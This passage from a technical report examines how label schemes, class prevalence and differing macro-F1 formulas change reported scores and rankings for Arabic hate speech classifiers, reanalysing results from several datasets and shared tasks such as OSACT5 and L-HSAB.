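Althobaiti's F1 scores are 81.8% for detecting hate speech and 45.1% for identifying its type, a gap of 36.7 points. Random guessing would score 50% with two equally common classes and 14.3% with seven. Subtracting these baselines leaves gains of 31.8 and 30.8 points, which differ by only 1 point.

But the maximum gain depends on the number of classes. A perfect classifier would gain 50 points with two classes and 85.7 with seven. Althobaiti's results are 64% and 36% of those maximums, so a large difference returns. Both corrections are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the classifier did about equally well on the two tasks.

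### The share of hateful tweets

Label schemes also affect how common the hateful class is, because a broader definition of hate covers more tweets. The merged classifier from the first example catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If those two rates stay the same, its F1 for hate depends only on the prevalence of hate:

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + f × (1 − h) ÷ h)

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate (the share of normal tweets wrongly flagged) and h is the share of tweets that are hateful. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. The table shows the results for four values of h:

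| Share hateful | Accuracy | F1 for hate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (about the share in ADHAR) | 0.875 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 20% (the example) | 0.920 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 5% (the share in OSACT4) | 0.943 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.7% (a random sample of tweets) | 0.949 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Accuracy rises while F1 for hate falls. The last row uses a real measurement from *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for which annotators labeled random samples of tweets posted on one day in 2022, in eight languages including Arabic. On average 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and the share was below 2% in every sample.

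*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that prevalence can change which of two classifiers looks better. A more cautious classifier than the one above might catch only 60% of hateful tweets but wrongly flag just 1% of normal ones. Its F1 for hate is lower than the first classifier's when 20% of tweets are hateful (0.73 against 0.80), but higher when 5% are hateful (0.67 against 0.58).

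The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows with artificial data that a method can score a higher F1 on a harder dataset than on an easier one if the harder dataset has more positive examples.

Researchers can correct F1 for prevalence if they know a classifier's recall and false-positive rate. *Steering LLMs?* does this by recalculating F1 as if every dataset had the same chosen share of positive examples. A reader could compare two published hate speech detectors this way by putting the same share h into the formula, if both papers gave their confusion matrices.

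The correction assumes that the error rates would stay the same on another dataset, and they often won't. The class "not hateful" can contain both harmless tweets and ordinary insults, which are easier to mistake for hate. If a classifier wrongly flags 20% of the insults and 1% of the harmless tweets, its false-positive rate is about 6% when a quarter of the non-hateful tweets are insults, and about 2% when one in twenty are. Tonneau and colleagues observed this confusion in the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful. On average, about a third of them were offensive but not hateful.

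### Two formulas with one name

Even with the same tweets, classes and predictions, two papers can report different macro F1 scores. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, describe two formulas in common use:

- Averaged F1: calculate F1 for each class and take the mean.
- F1 of averages: take the mean of the class precisions and the mean of the class recalls, then calculate the harmonic mean of those two numbers.

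This report's examples use averaged F1. Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. Both formulas give 0.65 for the first example, because the classifier predicts each class as often as it occurs. They differ when a classifier predicts some classes too often and others too rarely, as in the last row of the prevalence table, where averaged F1 is 0.58 and F1 of averages is 0.68.

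Averaged F1 and F1 of averages can differ by as much as 0.5. Suppose a dataset has 10,100 normal tweets and 100 hateful ones, and a classifier labels 100 of the normal tweets normal and everything else hateful. Precision is 100% and recall about 1% for the normal class, and the reverse for the hateful class. Each class therefore has an F1 of about 0.02, and so does their average. But mean precision and mean recall are both about 0.5, so F1 of averages is about 0.5.

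Opitz and Burst also give an example in which the two formulas rank a pair of classifiers differently. Something similar happened in a competition on offensive language. Struß, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 Shared Task*, ranked systems that sorted German tweets into abuse, insult, profanity and other. They call their measure a macro-average F-score and don't print its formula, but the published figures match F1 of averages. Recalculating averaged F1 from the class scores gives a different order for the ten best runs, five of which appear below:

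| Run | Official rank | F1 of averages | Averaged F1 | Rank by averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPB, run 1 | 1 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 5 |
| FoSIL, run 2 | 2 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 4 |
| bertZH, run 2 | 4 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 1 |
| UPB, run 2 | 5 | 52.5 | 51.1 | 3 |
| TUWienKBS, run 2 | 7 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 2 |

The winning run drops to fifth place when its score is the average of the class F1 scores rather than the F1 of average precision and average recall. Its precision for profanity was 56% but its recall was only 17%, and the F1 of averages penalises such an imbalance less. In the competition's two-class task, the leading runs had closer precision and recall, and the choice of formula changed the winner's score by less than 0.1 points. Averaging the class F1 scores lowered another two-class run's score by 3.6 points because that run had missed most of the offensive tweets.

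Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 because researchers usually choose macro F1 to give rare and common classes equal weight. That is sensible advice for new papers, but when older papers don't give their formula, a lead of one or two points may disappear when the scores are recalculated with the other formula.

### Whether correcting for chance makes scores comparable

Several other measures have a fixed score for guessing. Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the accuracy expected by chance:

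kappa = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Chance is the sum, over all classes, of each class's share of the true labels multiplied by its share of the predictions. In the first example this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66, so kappa is 0.20 ÷ 0.34 = 0.59. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has the same numerator and a slightly different denominator, and it equals kappa when the classifier predicts every class as often as it occurs. Macro recall, which some papers call balanced accuracy, is the mean of the class recalls.

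Opitz compared these measures by their mathematical properties. Kappa and MCC are zero for guessing, whatever the number of classes. With K classes, macro recall is 1/K for any kind of guessing, whereas macro F1 can fall below that. Macro recall is the only one of these measures that stays the same when class prevalence changes but the error rates within each class do not. For the classifier in the prevalence table, macro recall is 0.875 in every row, while kappa falls from 0.75 when 20% of tweets are hateful to 0.55 when 5% are.

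A kappa of zero means that a classifier does no better than guessing, whatever the number of classes or the share of normal tweets, whereas accuracy and weighted F1 have no fixed score that means this.

Guessing gets the same kappa under every label scheme, but higher kappa scores still aren't comparable. Merging the hate classes in the first example raises kappa from 0.59 to 0.75. Asking only about religious hate lowers it to 0.44, even though that change raised macro F1. In the example with 200 hateful and 20 normal tweets, merging lowers kappa from 0.84 to 0.45 without changing accuracy.

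Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that, leaving aside trivial cases, any table with three or more classes contains one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. The proof compares the number of confusions between two classes with the number expected by chance. In the first example, the two kinds of hate have 6 confusions where chance would produce 2, a ratio of 3. Normal tweets and religious hate have 4 where chance would produce 16, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio for the whole table is 14 to 34, or 0.41. Merging a pair with a higher ratio than this raises kappa, and merging a pair with a lower ratio reduces it. Because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the pairs' ratios, there is always at least one pair above it and one below it unless all the ratios are equal.

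A researcher could therefore choose mergers that improve kappa, and Warrens warns against changing a set of categories on statistical grounds alone. With a favourable choice of mergers, kappa for the crop maps rose in 35 of the 37 areas and fell by no more than 0.002 in the other two.

Macro recall doesn't depend on how common each class is, so *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing between language models that judge other models' answers. For hate speech, that independence can hide low precision. When 0.7% of tweets are hateful, the classifier in the prevalence table still has a macro recall of 0.875, but nine out of ten tweets it flags are not hateful. Moderators who had to check them would probably care more about precision.

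None of these measures can correct for different definitions of hate speech, because they all take the true labels as given. Return to the merged example, in which the classifier wrongly flagged four normal tweets. Suppose all four insult a single person without mentioning any group. Annotators who count every insult as hate, as those of Omar and colleagues did, would label these four tweets hateful. The tweets and the predictions are the same, but the scores are not:

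| | Hate means attacks on groups | Hate includes the four personal insults |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Macro F1 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| MCC | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Macro recall | 0.875 | 0.92 |

The broader definition doesn't always raise the scores. If the normal tweets had also contained six personal insults that the classifier didn't flag, macro recall under the broader definition would be 0.83 instead of 0.92, and kappa would be 0.74. Whether the scores rise or fall depends on how the classifier handles the tweets that only one definition includes, and a published confusion matrix doesn't list those tweets separately.

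## Experiments that score the same tweets with two, three, five and six classes

Some researchers have trained systems on the same Arabic tweets under several label schemes. A system that learns each scheme separately can still make different mistakes each time. Alsafari, Sadaoui and Mouhoub ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Effect of Word-Embedding Models on Hate and Offensive Speech Detection* (2020). To find out which neural networks work best for Arabic hate speech, they tested every network with two, three and six classes.

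### One collection, three schemes

Three native speakers labelled the tweets at three levels, each of which splits a class from the level above:

| Label scheme | Classes and number of tweets |
|---|---|
| Two classes | clean 3,480; offensive or hateful 1,860 |
| Three classes | clean 3,480; offensive 437; hate 1,423 |
| Six classes | clean 3,480; offensive 437; religious hate 321; gender hate 352; nationality hate 368; ethnicity hate 382 |

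The two-class task is to detect any unacceptable language, not hate speech in particular. The same labels could also be used to separate the 1,423 hateful tweets from the other 3,917, but Alsafari and colleagues didn't test that.

The four kinds of hate are about equally common, probably because of how the tweets were chosen. Alsafari's doctoral thesis, *Hate and Offensive Speech Detection on Arabic Social Media*, describes search strategies built around religion, ethnicity, nationality and gender. The classes therefore suit these tweets better than a random sample, which would probably contain other kinds of hate and very few examples of some of these four.

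Alsafari and colleagues used 60% of the tweets for training, 10% for development and 30%, or about 1,600, for testing. They compared four networks:

- a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for telling combinations of neighbouring words
- a GRU, which reads a tweet word by word and keeps a running memory
- a BiLSTM, which does the same in both directions
- a hybrid of the CNN and the BiLSTM

Each network represents words as lists of numbers called embeddings. These can start out random, or a program can learn them in advance from a large amount of unlabelled text. Alsafari and colleagues trained five sets of embeddings on the same 19.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, United Nations documents and Twitter. Two came from word2vec, two from fastText, which also takes parts of words into account, and one from GloVe. For both word2vec and fastText, one set used skip-gram, which learns to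 predict a word's neighbours, and the other used CBOW, which learns to predict a word from its neighbours. Random embeddings were the baseline.

Alsafari and colleagues combined four networks with six kinds of embeddings to make 24 systems. They trained each system 15 times per scheme, with different random starting values, and averaged the scores. Twenty-four systems and three schemes make 72 classifiers, but they report both 144 and 114. They also report both 5,340 and 5,360 tweets. The figures of 72 classifiers and 5,340 tweets are more reliable, because the results tables contain 72 scores and the class sizes add up to 5,340.

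### The scores fall, but so do the baselines

All 24 systems had a lower macro F1 with three classes than with two, and a lower one again with six:

| | Two classes | Three classes | Six classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best macro F1 | 87.22 | 76.09 | 71.06 |
| Lowest macro F1 | 79.47 | 63.95 | 36.81 |
| Always answering "clean" | 39 | 26 | 13 |
| Best score, rescaled | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The last two rows are not in the paper. They apply the chance baselines from the arithmetic above to its class sizes and scores. Rescaling puts the best possible guessing at 0 and perfect classification at 1:

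rescaled score = (macro F1 − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

By this rough measure, the six-class result is no worse than the three-class result, although its macro F1 is five points lower. The order depends on the baseline. If always answering "clean" counts as 0 instead, the rescaled scores for two, three and six classes are 0.79, 0.68 and 0.67. With both baselines, the three-class and six-class results are nearly equal and the two-class result is clearly better.

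Althobaiti's scores fell much further on this scale, from 0.64 to 0.36, probably because some types of hate had almost no training examples. The smallest class in Alsafari and colleagues' training set had about 190 examples.

### Where the points were lost

Alsafari and colleagues don't report F1 for individual classes, but their averages allow an estimate. The best two-class system had an average precision of 86.2% and recall of 88.8%. Given the class sizes, these figures are consistent with an F1 of about 0.90 for clean tweets and 0.84 for offensive or hateful ones. If the best systems classified clean tweets equally well under the other schemes, the remaining classes would have an average F1 of about 0.69 with three classes and 0.67 with six.

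On this estimate, separating offensive from hateful tweets lowered the F1 scores of those classes by about 15 points on average, and dividing hate into four kinds lowered them by only two more. Most of the fall in macro F1 from 76 to 71 would then come from the averaging, because clean tweets, which are easy to recognise, count for a third of the score with three classes and a sixth with six.

Shared vocabulary may explain why offensive and hateful tweets are harder to tell apart than different kinds of hate. People can use the same insults against a neighbour as against a nation. In L-HSAB, the Arabic word for "dog" is among the ten most common words in both the abusive and the hateful tweets. But tweets that attack women and tweets that attack Kurds usually name different groups, and even a simple classifier can learn to recognise those names.

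### The choice of scheme changes the ranking

With two classes, the CNN with random embeddings scored slightly lower than the BiLSTM with word2vec skip-gram embeddings (83.53 against 84.14), but with six classes it scored almost five points higher (66.32 against 61.40).

Other pairs of systems also change order. The 24 systems form 276 pairs, and in 39 of these the system that scores higher with two classes scores lower with six. Many of the gaps are small, and the paper doesn't state how much the scores varied over the 15 runs, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. The best system was a CNN with word2vec skip-gram embeddings on two classes and a CNN with fastText skip-gram embeddings on three and six, but the winning margin was less than one point each time.

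The scheme can also affect the answer to a research question, such as whether it helps to learn embeddings in advance. The table shows how many points each network gained or lost when fastText CBOW embeddings replaced random ones:

| Network | Two classes | Three classes | Six classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | −4.1 | −4.7 | −12.8 |
| GRU | +2.6 | +5.5 | +18.8 |
| BiLSTM | +1.5 | +2.2 | −3.5 |
| Hybrid | +0.5 | −3.7 | −9.2 |

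These embeddings helped three of the four networks on the two-class task, but on the six-class task they helped only the GRU, which had done very badly with random embeddings.

The gap between the best and worst systems also grew with the number of classes, from 8 points with two classes to 12 with three and 34 with six. As a result, the best six-class score is higher than eight of the 24 three-class scores. If one paper had reported a system with three classes and another a system with six, the six-class paper could easily have had the higher F1, even though every system did worse on six classes than on three.

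### Two classes and three on L-HSAB

Mulki, Haddad and colleagues (2019), in *L-HSAB*, scored two older classifiers on three-class and two-class tasks, using their collection of 3,650 normal, 1,728 abusive and 468 hateful Levantine tweets. The two-class task merged the abusive and hateful tweets. Both test sets had 682 normal tweets, and the 359 abusive and 129 hateful tweets in the three-class set add up to the 488 in the merged class, so the test tweets were almost certainly the same.

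| Classifier | F1, two classes | F1, three classes | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.6 | 74.4 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.0 | 66.8 | 83.2 | 78.6 |

Both classifiers lost 15.2 points of F1. Naive Bayes, which treats each word or short phrase as a separate piece of evidence, was 7.6 points ahead under both schemes. Mulki and colleagues list the best of several runs with different settings for each scheme, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

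The three-class accuracy for Naive Bayes doesn't fit the other figures. An accuracy of 88.4% on 1,170 tweets means about 136 mistakes. With so few mistakes, average recall could be as low as the reported 70.8% only if the classifier missed about 100 or more of the 129 hateful tweets, but then it could not have reached the reported macro F1 of 74.4%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or follow a different definition, so it would be unsafe to conclude that adding the third class lowered Naive Bayes's accuracy by only two points.

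The paper doesn't name its formula for F1 either. Its scores, like those of Alsafari and colleagues, are lower than the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, so both teams probably averaged the class F1 scores. With the harmonic mean, the drop for Naive Bayes would have been 12 points instead of 15.

Annotators also found the third class the hardest to agree on. Mulki and colleagues write that their three annotators identified abusive tweets in the same way, but that their judgements of hate depended more on background knowledge and personal assumptions. Merging the classes removes every disagreement about whether an insult is hateful. Some of the 15 points may therefore reflect uncertain labels rather than weak classifiers.

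The guidelines count a tweet as hateful only if it also contains abusive language, so merging the hateful and abusive classes should be safe. The published example of hate, however, is a claim that having a daughter brings disgrace, which demeans women without an insult or a swear word. An annotator who looked for abusive words might have labelled it normal.

### Tunisian comments, and a score that rose

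T-HSAB (Haddad and colleagues, 2019) has the same three classes as L-HSAB but contains 6,039 Tunisian comments from several social networks. Charfi and colleagues report that 63% are normal, 19% abusive and 18% hateful, so hateful comments are more than twice as common as in L-HSAB. Naive Bayes again did best, with an F1 of 92.3% on the two-class task.

The three-class score is less certain. *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (Gharbi, Arfaoui and colleagues, 2021) reports it as 83.6% for Naive Bayes, but elsewhere attributes the same figure to a support vector machine on the two-class task. The two statements can't both be right, although the team had good access to the original results because one member, Hatem Haddad, also worked on T-HSAB. If the first is correct, adding the third class lowered the Naive Bayes score by 8.7 points, a little over half the drop on L-HSAB.

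Gharbi and colleagues also collected 10,091 new Tunisian comments by searching for words typical of abuse and hate. Only 818 of them were normal. When they merged the new comments with T-HSAB, their best F1 was 93% with two classes and 85% with three, a drop of about the same size.

On the new comments alone, however, the score rose with the number of classes. The best three-class F1 was 89%. Splitting hate into racism, sexism, homophobia, religion and "others" made seven classes, and F1 then ranged from 91% to 96%. The classifiers correctly labelled every test comment in the two rarest classes, homophobia and religion.

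The likely cause is how Gharbi and colleagues balanced the classes. They copied comments from the rarer classes until each had at least half as many as the abusive class. The 110 training comments about religion became 2,455, so each appeared about 22 times. Gharbi and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the classifiers memorised the copied comments instead of learning to recognise other comments of the same kind.

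Overfitting alone doesn't explain high scores on new comments, though, because a classifier that has only memorised its training data should do badly on texts it has never seen. Perfect results on the rarest classes suggest that some training comments also ended up in the test set, or that the scores come from data used in training. Either way, this exception is weak evidence that dividing hate into more classes can make the task easier.

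### Five classes on ArHS

Duwairi and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of networks on the 9,833 tweets of ArHS. Their best accuracy was 81% with two classes (hate and normal), 74% with three (hate, abusive and normal) and 73% with all five, three of which are kinds of hate. They also tested these schemes on ArHS combined with other datasets.

As in Alsafari and colleagues' results, most of the drop in score came from adding a third class for abusive tweets. Dividing hate into three kinds lowered the score by only one more point. If the same predictions had produced both the three-class and the five-class result, the classifier would have confused the three kinds of hate with one another in only about 100 of the 9,833 tweets. This estimate is rough because the networks were trained separately on each scheme and the best one was not always the same. A plain CNN did best with two classes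 and tied for best with three, but two networks that combined a CNN with an LSTM did best with five.

The first drop is harder to interpret. A scheme with only "hate" and "normal" has no obvious place for abusive tweets. Researchers could label them hateful, label them normal or leave them out, and each choice creates a different two-class task. The published figures are also accuracies, on which rare classes have little effect, so a seven-point loss on ArHS can't be compared with an 11-point loss in macro F1 elsewhere.

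### Recent experiments with prompts and memes

Newer experiments make a similar comparison with more recent models but don't use tweets. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to write 24,051 safe and unsafe chatbot requests in standard Arabic and five dialects. Systems had to identify the unsafe requests and then assign each one to one of seven categories, such as fraud, self-harm or hate speech.

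The team got the best results from MARBERTv2, a language model pre-trained on about a billion Arabic tweets, after training it further on these prompts. Its macro F1 was 0.95 with two classes and 0.90 with seven. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that relied on word and letter patterns, fell from 0.93 to 0.85. Four general language models with seven to nine billion parameters, given only 14 examples, scored 0.70–0.74 with two classes and 0.58–0.69 with seven.

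After rescaling, MARBERTv2's score falls only from 0.90 with two classes to 0.88 with seven. The general models improve, with their best score rising from 0.48 to 0.64, whereas the raw score fell from 0.74 to 0.69. This doesn't show that seven classes are easier than two in general, because the seven-class task leaves out the safe prompts. A model has to identify the kind of harm a prompt involves, but not whether it is harmful. Alsafari and colleagues kept their clean tweets in the six-class task, so their systems had to do both at once.

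*AHA-Memes* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 5,000 Arabic memes. One task was to decide whether a meme was hateful. The other was to assign it one or more types, which included forms of attack, such as mocking or dehumanisation, and harmless types, such as humour. The best macro F1 was 0.768 on the first task and 0.340 on the second. A system that always chose the most common answer would have scored 0.399 and 0.050.

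Ranking reversals occurred here too:

| System | Hateful or not | Type of meme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the memes | 0.768 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no training on the memes | 0.711 | 0.340 |
| MARBERTv2, trained on the text of the memes | 0.709 | 0.263 |
| GPT-5, no training on the memes | 0.628 | 0.301 |

MARBERTv2 scored eight points higher than GPT-5 on the two-class task but almost four points lower on the finer one. On the two-class task, GPT-5 recognised only 28% of the hateful memes, against 60% for MARBERTv2, which had learned the annotators' threshold for hate from 3,500 labelled memes. The two-class score therefore depends heavily on how readily a system labels a meme hateful. On the finer task, GPT-5 could also raise its score by distinguishing humour from sarcasm, which has nothing to do with detecting hate.

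GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The results are still evidence that changing the label scheme can change the ranking of modern systems, not only that of the small networks of 2020.

### The size of the drop and the size of the classes

The next table lists the best of these scores under each scheme, so the scores in one row may come from different systems. The change is the difference in points between the scores under the coarsest and finest schemes. The smallest class is the rarest in the finest scheme, counted over the whole collection.

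| Collection | Measure | Two classes | Three classes | Finer scheme | Change | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA-Memes | macro F1 | 76.8 | – | 34.0 (ten types) | −42.8 | 17 |
| Alsafari and colleagues | macro F1 | 87.2 | 76.1 | 71.1 (six) | −16.2 | 321 |
| L-HSAB | F1 | 89.6 | 74.4 | – | −15.2 | 468 |
| T-HSAB | F1 | 92.3 | 83.6 (uncertain) | – | −8.7 | 1,078 |
| ArabicDialectSafety | macro F1 | 95 | – | 90 (seven) | −5 | 1,347 |
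| T-HSAB with the new Tunisian comments | F1 | 93 | 85 | – | −8 | 4,233 |
| New Tunisian comments alone | F1 | – | 89 | 96 (seven) | +7 | 134 |
| ArHS | accuracy | 81 | 74 | 73 (five) | −8 | not listed |

In the first six rows, the drop is generally smaller where the rarest class is larger. The number of classes predicts the drop less well. The score fell by five points when the chatbot prompts went from two classes to seven, but by 15 when L-HSAB went from two to three. Six collections are too few to establish a rule, especially since their texts, systems and definitions differ and a meme can have several types. But the pattern makes sense, because a classifier has fewer examples of a rare class to learn from.

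These experiments can't fully separate the effect of having more classes from the effect of having smaller ones, because dividing a class always leaves fewer examples in each part. Alsafari and colleagues had about 850 hateful tweets for training in the three-class task, but only 190 to 230 for each kind of hate in the six-class task. A researcher could reduce the training data for the three-class task until its hate class also had about 200 tweets. If the score fell to the six-class level, class size would explain the difference. A researcher could also collect several hundred more tweets for each kind of hate and see whether the six-class score rose.

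Training a separate system for each scheme also complicates the comparison, because F1 can then change with the learning as well as the scoring. Merging a six-class system's predictions into two classes and comparing the result with the output of a system trained on two classes would show how much of the change comes from each. Neither Alsafari and colleagues nor Mulki and colleagues published the predictions or confusion matrices needed to do this.

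The small test sets also make scores for the finer label schemes less certain. Only about 96 of the test tweets in the Alsafari collection express religious hate, so the choice of test tweets can shift a system's recall on that class by several points. Training each system 15 times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run used the same test tweets. A lead of one or two points on the six-class task might therefore disappear with a different sample.

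The drop also varied too much between systems for any standard correction to work. On the tweets of Alsafari and colleagues, going from two classes to six lowered F1 by 16 points for the CNN with fastText skip-gram embeddings and by 44 points for the GRU with random embeddings.

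## Shared tasks: many systems on one fixed dataset

In a shared task, the organisers choose the texts, the labels and the metric, and every team's system classifies the same test set without access to the correct labels. Scores from the same shared task are therefore among the most comparable published scores.

Five shared tasks on Arabic text ran between 2020 and 2025. OffensEval 2020 covered offensive language in Arabic and four other languages (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020, *SemEval-2020 Task 12*). OSACT4 added hate speech (Al-Khalifa, Magdy and colleagues, 2020, *The 4th Workshop on Open-Source Arabic Corpora and Processing Tools*). In *ArMI at FIRE 2021* (Mulki and Ghanem, 2021), teams had to detect misogyny and identify its form. OSACT5 added the type of hate (Mubarak, Al-Khalifa and Al-Thubaity, 2022, *Overview of OSACT5 Shared Task on Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech*).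 In the *MAHED Shared Task* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), teams built systems to distinguish hate from hope.

All scores in the table are macro F1, except in the first ArMI task, where the organisers ranked systems by accuracy.

| Contest | Texts | Labels | Class shares | Baseline | Best score | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2020, Arabic | 10,000 | offensive, not offensive | 20% offensive | 44.4 | 90.2 | 53 |
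| OSACT4, offensive language | the same 10,000 | offensive, not offensive | 20% offensive | not listed | 90.5 | 14 |
| OSACT4, hate speech | the same 10,000 | hate, not hate | 5% hate | not listed | 95.2 (disputed below) | 13 |
| ArMI 2021, misogyny | 9,833 | misogyny, none | 61% misogyny | 88 (accuracy) | 91.9 (accuracy) | 6 |
| ArMI 2021, form of misogyny | the same 9,833 | seven forms, none | 39% none, 36% discredit, under 1% sexual harassment | 43 | 66.5 | 5 |
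| OSACT5, offensive language | 12,698 | offensive, clean | 35% offensive | 39.4 | 85.2 | 17 |
| OSACT5, hate speech | the same 12,698 | hate, not hate | 11% hate | 47.2 | 83.1 | 12 |
| OSACT5, type of hate | the same 12,698 | six types, not hate | 89% not hate | 13.5 | 52.8 | 10 |
| MAHED 2025, hate and hope | 9,843 | hate, hope, neither | 19% hate, 28% hope | 53 | 72.3 | 28 entries |
| MAHED 2025, joint task | 8,515 | twelve emotions / offensive or not / hate or not | 29% offensive, 5% hate | 50 | 57.8 | 11 entries |

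MAHED also had a contest on hateful memes, which seven systems entered and the best won with 79.6%.

These shared tasks use two kinds of baseline, so margins over the baseline are not directly comparable. The baseline at OffensEval and OSACT5 is a program that always gives the most common label, while at ArMI and MAHED it is a trained language model. The best OffensEval system beat its baseline by 46 points, compared with 19 for the best MAHED system. However, a program that always answered "neither" would have scored only 23% at MAHED, 49 points below the winner.

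### Two contests on the same tweets

OSACT4 and OffensEval used the same tweets, the same offensive labels and the same split. In both contests, 402 of the 2,000 test tweets are offensive. Scores for offensive language are therefore comparable across the two, and several entrants appear in both rankings under the same name:

| Entrant | OSACT4 | OffensEval |
|---|---|---|
| ALT | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| AMR-KELEG | 89.6 | 89.6 |
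| iaf7 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Bushr | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| SAJA | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| fatemah (Husain) | 89.8 | 81.5 |

AMR-KELEG and iaf7 probably entered the same system twice. SAJA's score rose by ten points, perhaps because its system had improved, and only Husain's score fell by more than two points. OSACT4 was held first, so its entrants may have known how well they did on these tweets before the later task.

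The other columns of the OSACT4 results suggest why. In both of Husain's results, recall equals accuracy, at 90.2% for offensive language and 95.9% for hate speech. This is not true of any other entrant's results. Recall always equals accuracy when it is averaged across classes weighted by size, because the weighted average is the share of all tweets labelled correctly. Husain's F1 scores are therefore almost certainly weighted F1, although the ranking is by macro F1.

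Husain's system cannot have reached a macro F1 of 95.2% for hate speech. Its accuracy of 95.9% means it misclassified about 82 of the 2,000 test tweets, and only 101 of the 2,000 were hateful. Even if it had found every hateful tweet and all 82 errors were false alarms, its macro F1 would be 84.5%. The published precision and F1 best fit a system that found about 33 of the 101 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 14 others. Such a system would have a macro F1 of about 71%, which would put Husain around eighth instead of first. Marc Djandji's team, which used AraBERT and scored 82.3%, would have won.

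This also undermines Husain's main conclusion, that extensive text preprocessing greatly improves hate speech detection. Husain reports an F1 of 67% without this preprocessing and 95% with it. But the 67% is a macro average, since recall (63%) differs from accuracy (96%) in that result. If the macro F1 with preprocessing was about 71%, the gain was about four points rather than 28. Some of that gain could come from the change of test set, because the lower score was measured on the development tweets.

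Husain's apparent 13-point lead over Althobaiti on hate speech therefore came from the choice of average. On macro F1, Husain would be about ten points behind, although the two systems classified different tweets.

### What a ranking can show

A small lead in F1 is weak evidence that one system is better than another, even when both are scored on the same test set. The top two Arabic systems at OffensEval scored 0.9017 and 0.9016. Labelling one more offensive tweet correctly would have raised a system's score by about 0.001, ten times the gap between them.

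The rules for choosing an official run can also decide a close contest. Each OSACT5 team could name two runs, but only the first counted. Meta AI's first run for hate speech scored 82.7%, and its second scored 83.2%, above the winner's 83.1%.

A contest ranks whole systems, so its results are weak evidence about the methods inside them. At ArMI, the winning team combined several versions of MARBERT and reached a macro F1 of 91.4% for misogyny detection. The IsEy team also used MARBERT but scored below 49%, and its accuracy was lower than if it had labelled every tweet misogynistic. The cause was probably a mistake in training or in the submitted file. A reader who saw only IsEy's result might wrongly conclude that MARBERT was unsuitable for the task.

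Some results also never appear. Ten teams submitted predictions for the type of hate at OSACT5, but the overview lists scores for only four.

### Accuracy and macro F1 at OSACT5

OSACT5 used the emoji collection, with its test set of 2,541 tweets. The Tunisian team iCompass won both the hate speech task and the type of hate task:

| Task | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate or not hate | 94.1% | 83.1% |
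| Type of hate | 91.9% | 52.8% |

Always answering "not hate" gives 89.3% accuracy on both tasks. The winner's accuracy is less than five points higher on the first task and less than three points higher on the second.

The overview doesn't include confusion matrices, but the winner's accuracy and average recall are enough to reconstruct one for the two-class task:

| | Predicted hate | Predicted not hate |
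|---|---|---|
| Truly hate (about 272) | 169 | 103 |
| Truly not hate (about 2,269) | 47 | 2,222 |

F1 is 0.97 for "not hate" and 0.69 for hate, which gives the published average of 0.83. The system missed 38% of the hateful tweets, but these misses are only 4% of the test set, so they reduce accuracy by only four points. Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and colleagues (2022), in *UPV at the Arabic Hate Speech 2022 Shared Task*, gave a similar explanation for the gap in their own results, suspecting that their systems had learned to favour the larger class.

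The overview's precision and recall figures are averages over all classes, although it describes them as figures for the offensive or hateful class. The baseline shows this, since it never predicts hate but has a listed recall of 50% instead of zero. The iCompass system has a listed recall of 80%, but it found about 62% of hateful tweets.

The score for classifying the type of hate depends on whether "not hate" is one of the averaged classes. Mubarak and colleagues list it as a label beside the six types, and the baseline's average recall confirms that it is included. That recall should be one divided by the number of classes, and the published figure is 0.143, or one seventh. With only the six types, it would have been 0.167.

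The winner made about 150 errors on the two-class task and 206 on the seven-class task. If its system flagged the same tweets as hateful in both tasks, the 56 extra errors are hateful tweets that it correctly flagged but assigned to the wrong type. These errors lower accuracy by only 2.2 points.

Macro F1 falls by 30 points because six of the seven classes it averages are now types of hate. If F1 for "not hate" was again about 0.97, the six types averaged about 0.45. The six types are also very unequal in size, with 641 tweets of gender hate in the whole collection, 366 about race, ethnicity or nationality, 190 about ideology, 101 about social class, 38 about religion and three about disability.

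A system that found one of the two disability tweets in the test set, with no false alarms, would gain 9.5 points. That is ten times the winner's lead over the second-placed team:

| Entrant | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| iCompass | 91.9% | 52.8% |
| Meta AI | 92.6% | 51.9% |
| AlexU-AIC | 92.3% | 47.6% |
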